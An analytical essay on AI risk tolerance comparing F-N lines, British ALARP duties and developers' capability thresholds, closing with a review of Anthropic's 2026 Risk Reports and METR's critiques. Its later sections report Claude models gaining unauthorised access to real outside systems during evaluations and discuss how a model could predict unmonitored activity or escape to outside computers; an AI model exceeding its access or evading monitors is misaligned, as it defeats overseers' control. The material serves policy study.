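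SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that developers who set capability thresholds have already chosen a risk tolerance, perhaps without realising it. It recounts a typical conversation about whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient. One person fears an attack that could kill over a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and accepts it, because inaction seems at least as risky. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and further tests of the model won't settle that. If the developer doesn't publish its tolerance, outsiders can't challenge it. Campos and colleagues also fear that, without a stated tolerance, the risk will keep rising as models become more capable.

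An F-N line shows how far such a judgement departs from what other industries accept. Even spread over ten years, the 5% is 0.5% a year, which is 500,000 times the British limit for a million deaths on a line with a slope of 1. Someone could still defend the judgement, but they would have to explain why society should tolerate so much more risk from an AI model than from a chemical works.

A line also sets stricter probability limits for larger losses, which a single tolerance does not. Under a 1% limit on the chance of damage above $500 million, a model with a 0.9% chance of causing $500 billion in damage would pass. Multiplying probability by severity would rule this model out, because the larger loss must then have a probability below 0.001%. That is the same as a line with a slope of 1, so SaferAI's preferred formula already implies a risk-neutral slope.

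A fixed ceiling is attractive for a general-purpose model because a new use changes the estimate of risk but not the limit. Societal risk also rises as more people adopt a product. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, somebody dies about once a century. If it sells ten million, about 100 people die every year, although each car is as safe as before. On an F-N curve, the increase would appear at the left-hand end, which shows the frequency of accidents with one or more deaths.

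Khlaaf and Myers West distrust the emphasis on societal risk in AI policy. They cite Chauncey Starr's observation that autocracies and armies give societal risk too much weight in order to preserve themselves, while democracies also consider the risk to each individual. This is a good reason not to rely on a societal ceiling alone. Britain and the Netherlands limit individual risk as well, and an AI regulator could do the same to protect, say, a patient who relies on a chatbot.

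### Limits that nobody can check

The nuclear industry has had trouble with very small probabilities. Around 1970, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission informally aimed to limit the probability of a major accident to one in a million, and that of any single scenario to one in ten million. Wellock notes that nobody could verify such goals without generations of operating experience. General Electric put the odds of an accident in which the emergency shutdown fails when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A limit of one in 100 million on AI disasters would invite similar claims from companies with far less operating history.

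SaferAI draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear industry, arguing that the first risk estimates were poor but that producing them forced experts to publish their methods, which outsiders criticised and regulators helped to improve. The history partly supports this. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was criticised so fiercely that the US regulator partially rejected it four years later, yet it had identified weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. This is a strong argument for making estimates but a weaker one for setting a limit of one in 100 million, because reactor analysts could count valve and pump failures, while AI developers have few comparable records of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep the risk within a tolerance.

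The British anchor of 50 deaths is also far smaller than the disasters in question. A chemical plant holds a limited stock and has a limited number of neighbours, and British operators of the most hazardous sites must estimate how many people a major accident could kill. Extending the line from 50 deaths to eight billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million and enters a range where no industrial regulator has tested what society will accept.

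A ceiling could still be useful for detecting risks far above it. If a developer estimated the yearly chance of a million deaths at one in 1,000, that would be 100,000 times over the British line with a slope of 1. The estimate would still be far over the line even if the anchor were wrong by a factor of a hundred. The calculation would prove very little for a developer who claims to be just under the line.

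### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) raise a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, which would hold even if everyone knew the frequencies exactly. They argue that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable when judged against the sum of their limits. F-N lines do not always satisfy this condition.

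Evans and Høj give a counterexample with the limit F(N) ≤ 1/N. One system kills ten people once every ten years and another kills 100 people once a century, so each is exactly at its limit. Together they cause an accident with ten or more deaths 0.11 times a year, which is only 55% of their combined limit of 2/10, or 0.2.

The inconsistency can also let systems pass that should fail. Suppose both accidents were 50% more frequent. Each system would exceed its own line, but together they would cause accidents with ten or more deaths 0.165 times a year, still below 0.2. They would also pass at 100 deaths. Two AI developers in this position could comply with the ceiling by merging, without making anything safer.

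This happens because the verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. For example, under the British line with a slope of 1, a model's only risk might be an accident that kills 10,000 people, at twice the permitted frequency. It would kill 0.02 people a year on average and fail. Another model that ran at 90% of the permitted frequency for every size from one death to 10,000 would pass, although it would kill over four times as many people on average.

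Jongejan finds a related problem. Suppose a plant could have accidents that kill ten people and accidents that kill 100, and an official considers it just acceptable and sets the limit along its F-N curve. If engineers then eliminate the larger accidents, the plant could have one more small accident for each large one avoided and still meet the limit. That exchange is fair only if an accident that kills 100 people is no worse than one that kills ten.

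Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises the average harm from accidents, with extra weight for large ones if society wants it. Their rule is consistent, but for AI it would depend heavily on the least certain estimate, the chance of extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance counts as 8,000 expected deaths a year, enough to outweigh what a developer knows about ordinary accidents. An F-N curve at least shows accidents of different sizes separately, so people can see which part of the curve rests on guesswork.

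Jongejan concludes that F-N lines are hard to reconcile with the theory of rational choice but can still be practical tools for roughly balancing safety against other interests. This defence seems fair for AI too. When two systems share a line, combining them distorts the result by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of AI catastrophe. But the distortion can grow with the number of systems, so it matters how a regulator counts them.

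### What counts as one installation

HSE applies its anchor to a "single major industrial activity", which can be all the chemical units that one company controls on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Each of these has a physical location, but for AI the equivalent unit could be a model, a developer or the whole industry. If 20 developers each had five models, applying the limit to each model would permit 100 times as much total risk as applying the same limit to the whole industry.

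Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, but they also describe it as a budget for developers to use. They do not settle whether developers share one budget or each get the full amount. If every developer used the full amount, society would bear several times the risk it had accepted.

Companies can also exploit the boundaries of the unit being assessed. Jongejan reports that splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities may change whether its risk is acceptable, and that moving flights between two airlines can have the same effect. Until the Dutch government dropped the provision in 2004, its rules discouraged such splits by treating each part of a divided plant as a neighbour of the other, so the limit on individual risk would almost certainly have forced one part to close. An AI developer could divide its risk more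 easily, by calling a new version a separate model or moving it to a subsidiary.

The Dutch flood committee's method avoids much of this problem because it starts from a limit for the whole country. A regulator could set a ceiling for the AI industry first and then decide how to share it among developers. But the Dutch formula assumes the sites are independent, and AI models probably aren't. A criminal whom one model refuses can try another, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on its competitors'.

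Jongejan also objects to applying the same societal limit everywhere. He thinks limits should balance the cost of safety against its benefits, and so be stricter where reducing the risk is cheap. Suppose one developer hosts its model and can add a filter for dangerous biological questions at little cost, while another has published its weights and can't make users keep any filter. A uniform ceiling would set the same limit for both models. Once the hosted model was below that limit, its developer would have no duty to add the filter, even if it might save many lives.

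## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

The British ALARP duty requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even after they have met every numeric limit. Under this duty, the developer of the hosted model would still have to add the cheap biological filter.

### From a coal mine to three bands

The test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision about a miner killed when a stretch of mine road gave way. According to NEBOSH Revision's *Case Law* (2011), that stretch had no timber supports, although others did, and the Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much for the risk involved. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner can leave out a precaution only if it can show a "gross disproportion"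 between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

Parliament built the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 around the same phrase and extended the duty to cover the public. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this is more demanding than balancing costs against benefits, because the employer must take a precaution unless it can prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

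The numbers come from a policy separate from the duty itself, which contains none. That policy began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. The policy sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that, for a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

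The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) tells inspectors that the ALARP duty applies at every level of risk, not only in the middle band, as people often assume. An operator may do everything reasonably practicable and still face an unacceptable risk. It may also break the law by skipping a cheap precaution when its risk is already broadly acceptable, although inspectors would rarely pursue this.

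The two nuclear figures limit individual risk, so they give little protection against a rare catastrophe. Suppose an AI model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people in Britain. That is one expected death a year among about 70 million people, so the average person's risk is one in 70 million, far inside the broadly acceptable band. Even a one in 10,000 yearly chance that everybody dies would only just reach the upper limit. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guide for inspectors of hazardous installations, avoids this problem by having them consider individual and societal risk separately. If either justifies a safeguard, the operator must install it.

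### Pricing a safeguard

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. Inspectors compare the precautions on a site with recognised good practice. For new technologies and major hazards, an operator may also have to compare costs and benefits in money, which requires a value for preventing a death. This is the value of small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the price of a particular life. It is about £1 million in the inspectors' guide, and HSE raises it each year in line with growth in real GDP per head.

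The disproportion factor is the number of pounds an operator must be ready to spend for each pound of benefit. Neither the courts nor HSE have laid down a formula for it. At the Sizewell B inquiry John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for high ones. HSE's inspectors likewise use at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable band. The most an operator must spend each year is then:

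cut in yearly probability × deaths × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor

Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. It averts 0.9 expected deaths a year. At £2 million a death, a round figure that allows for growth and inflation since HSE's £1 million, the benefit is £1.8 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developer must install the safeguard if it costs up to £18 million a year.

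The remaining risk would still be ten times the limit for 10,000 deaths on the British F-N line with a slope of 1. If every further safeguard cost too much, the developer would have met its ALARP duty while exceeding that limit.

The factor makes a tenfold difference here, and its future in Britain is uncertain. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister, argues that the gross disproportion test helps to make British nuclear projects needlessly expensive. One reactor design was given costly air filters that cut emissions by only a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The review would require only proportionate measures, and notes that other countries don't use the word "gross". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) recounts that the Supreme Court considered the gross disproportion test in 2011, when Lord Mance called the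 phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) does not go quite that far, but it promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and aims to finish by the end of 2026. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors work from, and the final version is due in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). Anyone who applies the British test to AI should therefore state the disproportion factor rather than rely on the phrase "grossly disproportionate".

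### A model that inspects welds

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) carry out the calculation in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* for a real but narrow AI model, which sorts X-ray images of welds into four classes: sound, cracked, porous, or lacking penetration (the weld metal doesn't go deep enough). They define model risk as an expected cost, calculated by multiplying the probability of each combination of true weld state and model answer by the cost of the decision that follows, then adding up the results.

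The paper compares three ways of inspecting welds. A human inspector, assumed to be perfect, costs £350 an image. The model can also work alone, or it can refer welds to the inspector when it suspects either of the two more serious defects. This hybrid costs £44 for a sound weld, against £350 for the inspector. For a cracked weld it costs £3,441, against £1,350, because the model sometimes lets a crack through. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

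In tests on 246 images, the model caught all 60 welds that lacked penetration, but Di Francesco and colleagues still allow for the chance that it will miss one. Before looking at the results, they treat every possible classification as equally likely. After 60 successes, this leaves a chance of about one in 64 that the model will classify such a weld as sound. Under their assumptions, a failure costs nearly £100,000 on average, so this chance alone adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld.

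They then estimate that knowing the model's error rates exactly would be worth £5,107 for 100 images of welds that lack penetration. If further testing would cost more than that, they consider the model's risk ALARP. But this is a break-even rule, with a disproportion factor of 1. A factor between 2 and 10 would raise the figure to between about £10,000 and £51,000, so their rule is more lenient than the one HSE's inspectors apply.

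The method requires a list of situations, the decision that follows each answer, and the cost of each mistake. A construction firm could supply these even if it had built its weld inspector on a general-purpose model. The model's developer could not, because it would have to do so for every customer.

### When eight billion lives are at stake

The price of a safeguard also stops being informative when the possible death toll is large enough. The table applies the figures from the invented example, £2 million per death and a factor of 10, to an event that kills everyone alive.

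| Deaths in the event | Cut in yearly probability | Expected deaths averted a year | Most the developer must spend a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 0.9 | £18 million |
| 8 billion | 9 in 100,000 | 720,000 | about £14 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 | £160 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 8 | £160 million |

£14 trillion is several times what the British economy produces in a year. If that much spending were justified, every conceivable safeguard would be reasonably practicable, and so would abandoning the model. Yet HSE insist that ALARP does not mean taking every possible precaution. The lower rows are no more helpful. A developer might be able to argue that a safeguard reduces the chance of extinction, but nobody can measure whether the reduction is one in a million or one in a billion, and the required spending differs by a factor of a thousand.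 HSE advise varying the doubtful inputs to see whether the answer changes, but here it would change completely.

Feakins and colleagues propose ALARP as a solution to a related problem in safety cases for advanced AI. If an existential catastrophe counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it makes the risk infinite, and no developer could release anything. They suggest that a developer might deploy anyway once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't work arithmetically, because if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any safeguard that makes it less likely, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

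Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable could work as a matter of judgement. HSE's inspectors have a rule for cases where the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to justify rejecting a measure. If there is good reason to think serious harm could occur, however remote the chance, operators should take the measures that appear reasonable. For an AI developer, these might include screening biological questions and protecting the weights from theft. The rule is sensible for cheap and obvious safeguards but offers little help with an expensive one, such as a year's delay.

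### Working without a complete list of uses

ALARP has an advantage for a model whose uses are unknown, because a developer can judge a safeguard without knowing the total risk. ONR reduces ALARP to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it do that? If a filter costs £5 million a year and the biological scenario alone justifies spending £18 million, the developer must install it and doesn't need to estimate how much it would also help against chemical weapons or unforeseen misuse. Those benefits could only strengthen the case, provided the filter does no serious harm elsewhere.

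The burden of proof adds to this advantage. To reject a safeguard, the developer must show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the total reduction in foreseeable risk. An incomplete list of uses makes this harder to show, so the developer has an incentive to complete it. Under a fixed ceiling, the developer instead has an incentive to leave scenarios out, because each omission makes the model look safer.

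Under ALARP, a safeguard that halves the risk also counts as progress whether the model was far above a ceiling or far below it. When somebody invents a better filter, the duty becomes more demanding without a regulator choosing a new number, because operators must keep their precautions under review. HSE expects them to adopt new technology unless they can clearly show gross disproportion.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case that shows how a developer could do this. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer then records the remaining risk, and the person responsible either accepts it or funds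 further safeguards. An outsider can read the record and ask why the developer stopped there, even if nobody has estimated the probability of an attack.

But ONR expects operators to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence, so a misuse that nobody could have foreseen falls outside the legal duty until somebody notices it. A developer that hosts its model can then add safeguards, but one that has published the weights can add almost none. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which ALARP can do much to reduce the risk.

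New technology also lacks the good practice that most ALARP decisions rely on. HSE decides what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, unions and others, and it doesn't treat a standard as binding just because a few firms have adopted it. A firm may even drop a precaution that goes beyond the recognised standard. If one AI company screened all its biological queries, its competitors would have no duty to do the same until a regulator had assessed and endorsed the practice.

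### Who pays, who benefits and who decides

Critics object that ALARP weighs one party's money against another party's life. Edwards was at least paid by the mine, but the victims of an epidemic may have had no connection to the AI company whose savings on safety made the attack easier. The disproportion factor partly answers this objection, because at a factor of 10 the company must spend up to £10 to prevent £1 of harm to the public. The suggested factors are also higher for serious risks to the public than for risks to workers.

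The British rules also leave out some of the people who benefit. ONR counts costs to the operator, including lost profit, but not sacrifices made by other people. If a filter blocked harmless questions from thousands of biology students, their lost time would count only if they cancelled their subscriptions. A danger to health would count to some extent. In HSE's example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a bulk tank protects a site's neighbours but exposes the workers who handle the drums, and this added risk reduces the credit for the measure. A filter that kept a doctor from getting an answer about an infection would similarly put somebody's health at risk.

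This accounting, taken literally, would disadvantage developers who release their weights for free. They earn little from publishing, so they would sacrifice little by hosting the model instead, and the calculation leaves out the researchers who would lose access. Fingleton's proposed test would correct this because it takes into account whether a safeguard would prevent a desirable activity, but it would also give every developer a new argument against safeguards.

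Competition causes a different problem, because a developer that judges for itself what is reasonably practicable would find fewer safeguards practicable the more competition it faced. Suppose the £18 million safeguard would delay a release by a month, and the model will be in service for two years, so that the safeguard is worth at most £36 million. If customers wait, the company's profits are mostly postponed, and ONR tells inspectors to count only the additional expense. If customers go to a rival, the company might lose £100 million permanently, and the safeguard would no longer be reasonably practicable, even though the danger to the public is the same.

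In Britain, inspectors can challenge the operator's reasoning and a court can overrule its decision. Neither would accept that the company couldn't afford the measure. ONR also believes it has no lawful authority to weigh matters such as national defence, so an operator could not cite a race with a foreign power as a reason to omit a safeguard. However, the government plans to let ONR consider national security and economic growth. A regulator could further reduce the effect of competition by requiring every developer to install the same safeguard, so that no company lost customers by doing so. Without a regulator, the decision stays with the person Feakins and colleagues call the risk owner, who is likely to work for the developer.

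The most serious objection to ALARP is that, on its own, it permits any risk that is expensive enough to remove. Suppose an open-weight model has a one in 100 chance of causing an epidemic. Its developer might find that no affordable safeguard would still work once users can retrain the model, and could correctly conclude that the risk is already as low as reasonably practicable.

British nuclear regulation deals with this through the unacceptable band. If ONR judges a risk intolerable, it expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative, however much the operator has spent on safety. An AI regulator would need a similar upper limit, and would have to apply it to societal risk, since almost no model would exceed the individual limit of one in 10,000. For open-weight models, it would also have to apply the limit before release, since nobody can recall the copies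 afterwards.

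## Capability thresholds in place of a number

A regulator would need to estimate societal risk to apply an upper limit to it. Most leading AI developers doubt that anyone can yet estimate it well enough to decide whether to release a model, so they rely on capability thresholds.

The case for capability thresholds is mainly about evidence. A developer can give a model 100 hacking tasks this week and count how many it completes. An estimate of risk would also depend on guesses about the model's users. Suppose the tolerance is an annual risk of one in 10,000, and careful people produce estimates that range from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The release then depends on whose estimate the company adopts, and the company has a financial incentive to choose a low one.

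The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, accepts that thresholds should track risk. But it thinks AI developers lack the incident records and agreed methods that let older industries put numbers on risk, and it treats capability thresholds as the practical substitute.

### From a tolerance to a test

A company still has to decide where to put a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose that it first define how much risk would be too much, then use this limit to help choose its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. When a model is ready, the company would rely mainly on the thresholds, so it wouldn't have to estimate the risk again for each release.

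The second step needs a risk model of the kind that SaferAI recommends. For example, suppose a company will let a model add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Experts think ten groups a year would ask the model for help and that its safeguards would stop nine of them. The help that the remaining group gets must therefore not raise its chance of success by more than one in 10,000. The company sets its threshold at the test score where experts would expect a larger increase. If its safeguards stopped 99 groups in 100, it could tolerate an increase ten times as large. This method still relies on guesswork, but the company does it before a release is pending, when outsiders have time to criticise it.

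Koessler and colleagues think a stated tolerance would make it harder for a company to persuade itself, once a model is finished, that the risk is acceptable. The company would also have to act on its risk estimates instead of just recording them. It could divide its safety budget more consistently between risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the limit could reflect society's concerns. Because a tolerance doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard, it also avoids committing companies to methods that may turn out to be poor.

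But they concede that AI risk is hard to estimate and its consequences are hard to foresee, that a numeric limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that setting the limit requires difficult value judgements.

Of these objections, only the unreliability of risk estimates clearly favours capability thresholds. Like risk estimates, capability tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A company willing to understate a risk could just as easily run a weak test. As SaferAI argues, a company that picks a capability threshold has also accepted some level of risk, whether or not it says so. Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but never to settle them alone.

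### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them even during development for a Critical one.

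That definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but it uses the word "could" without specifying a likelihood. The British F-N line with a slope of 1 would allow an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, but OpenAI gives no corresponding figure. It also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the language of risk. Several of its thresholds apply when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Taken literally, calculating expected harm would mean multiplying a probability by a death toll. The phrase specifies neither, so testers have to test the model's capabilities and leave the expected harm to judgement.

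xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did publish numbers. As of November 2025, it required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like biological weapons. This is a failure rate for a filter on a particular set of questions. It depends on how the testers worded them, and a real attacker can reword a question as often as he likes. If each new wording had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, he would probably have his answer by the 14th attempt. Nor does the rate depend on whether the answers are any good. A weak model that answered every restricted query might be harmless, while a strong one that answered 1 in 1,000 might not.

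xAI's other limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and compares its statement with its answer without that pressure. The company uses this rate as a sign of whether people might lose control of a model. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass, which seems lax. But a better figure is hard to name, because nobody has shown how lying on this benchmark relates to the chance of losing control. A model that recognised the test could also score perfectly and still be dangerous.

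OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore describe a catastrophe without giving its probability, and xAI gives two rates without connecting either to a catastrophe.

### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

Anthropic also has capability thresholds, but it now rates the risk itself too. It published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026 and its second in August 2026, under a policy that no longer commits it to stop unilaterally if it cannot vouch for safety. The August report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

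The part on misalignment is the most systematic, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains into the model. Honest mistakes don't count. The risk is the expected catastrophic harm that such computations cause and nobody prevents.

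Anthropic then splits the risk in two ways. Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it exists, and otherwise unknown. It is pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, where tests should reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. This gives a sum of three terms:

risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment

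Each term is a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic fills in the factors with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Would somebody prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
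| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | (rated with probability) | Likely |

The three terms cover only eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the data for future models, and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic argues separately that the list is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment is low. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but not sufficient. The problem of unknown uses also arises inside the developer's own company, because Anthropic prepared for those eight dangers and its success in dealing with them is poor evidence about how it would handle a ninth.

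The breakdown is a real improvement on a bare verdict because critics can challenge one factor at a time, but Anthropic describes the factors in words, which can't be multiplied. Suppose the harm in the second row would be a catastrophe if nobody prevented it. One reader might fairly take "very low" to mean one in 1,000 a year and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance of prevention. The risk is then one in 2,500 a year, which would exceed the British limit even for an accident with 50 deaths. Another reader might just as fairly choose one in 100,000 and 80%, which gives one in 500,000, a risk 200 times smaller.

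Mowshowitz, who read the whole report, doesn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. He also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so the overall risk must be at least low, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic believes its arguments would probably support an overall rating of "very low". Perhaps "low" means something different for a part than for the total, an ambiguity that numbers would remove.

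Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If they lack this ability, the absence of evidence is reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance a model is dangerously misaligned is one in 50 before any monitoring, and that monitoring would reveal the problem 95% of the time. If the monitors find nothing, the chance falls to about one in 1,000. If the model can hide well enough that monitoring would reveal the problem only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about one in 62. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

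### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment risk changed more gradually than its labels did. In February it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low. It rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label stayed the same even though the risk had risen, and nobody outside the company could judge by how much. In August Anthropic raised the label to "low".

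The stated reason was a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, it found the fourth, which had happened in January, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

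According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating because of greater uncertainty, not new evidence about its models. The decision was controversial inside the company, with senior people on both sides.

Uncertainty and evidence are hard to keep separate here. The incidents provide fairly little evidence about whether Claude would knowingly attack anyone, since it had been told that the targets weren't real, but they provide more about detection. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times to do serious harm, that some of those attempts would be monitored, and that staff would then notice and intervene. Mowshowitz objects that the company overlooked the internet access in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to check.

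How the monitoring works also matters. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that models take in the company's most common coding tools. Suppose, for illustration, that it detected half of the bad actions it checked. It would then catch one attempt in eight, and would have a 93% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict which activity goes unmonitored, and the 93% would not apply if the attempts fell there. Mowshowitz also reports that in two cases, a second filter meant to remove false alarms discarded most of the genuine alarms.

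Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that those records contain no other similar break-in. It is weaker evidence about subtler sabotage, because the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, the classifiers did not run from then until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate it. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer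 would have seen a dangerous conversation.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic thinks that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

When it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every human message from the period. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk.

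This conclusion depends on whether any attacker knew about the gap, as a rough calculation with invented inputs shows. Suppose that one person in a million wants to build a biological weapon, that a model has 50 million public users, and that the classifiers stop 99% of the attempts. The public service then helps an average of 0.5 attackers. A random group of 50,000 contractors would include an average of 0.05 attackers, so leaving the classifiers off for them would increase the total by only a tenth. But if a single attacker had taken a contractor's job because of the gap, the gap would have helped more attackers than the whole public service. With real estimates, outsiders could see how much of Anthropic's reassurance depends on nobody having known about the gap.

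The gap also shows a limit of capability thresholds. Anthropic had judged that its models needed the safeguard and had built it. A company can do both and still leave the safeguard off for 50,000 people, because a capability threshold does not include the share of traffic that the safeguard covers. A risk estimate would have to include that share, but someone would still have had to think of the contractors, and Anthropic did not consider the platforms at all in its February report.

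Anthropic has since corrected that report, raising its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are other problems of this kind it hasn't found. Anthropic learned of a separate failure in April, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access on the day it received the report.

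### What METR's reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has tended to accept the rating while criticising the reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, agrees that the risk is very low, though not negligible, but finds several of the supporting claims weak.

METR's (2026) review of the February report's section on automated research is harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey asking its staff whether the model could do their work. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" risk rating. It agreed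 with the rating only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August rating on behalf of METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low.

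Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, which a model crosses when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the rate before AI began to help. Anthropic judged that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

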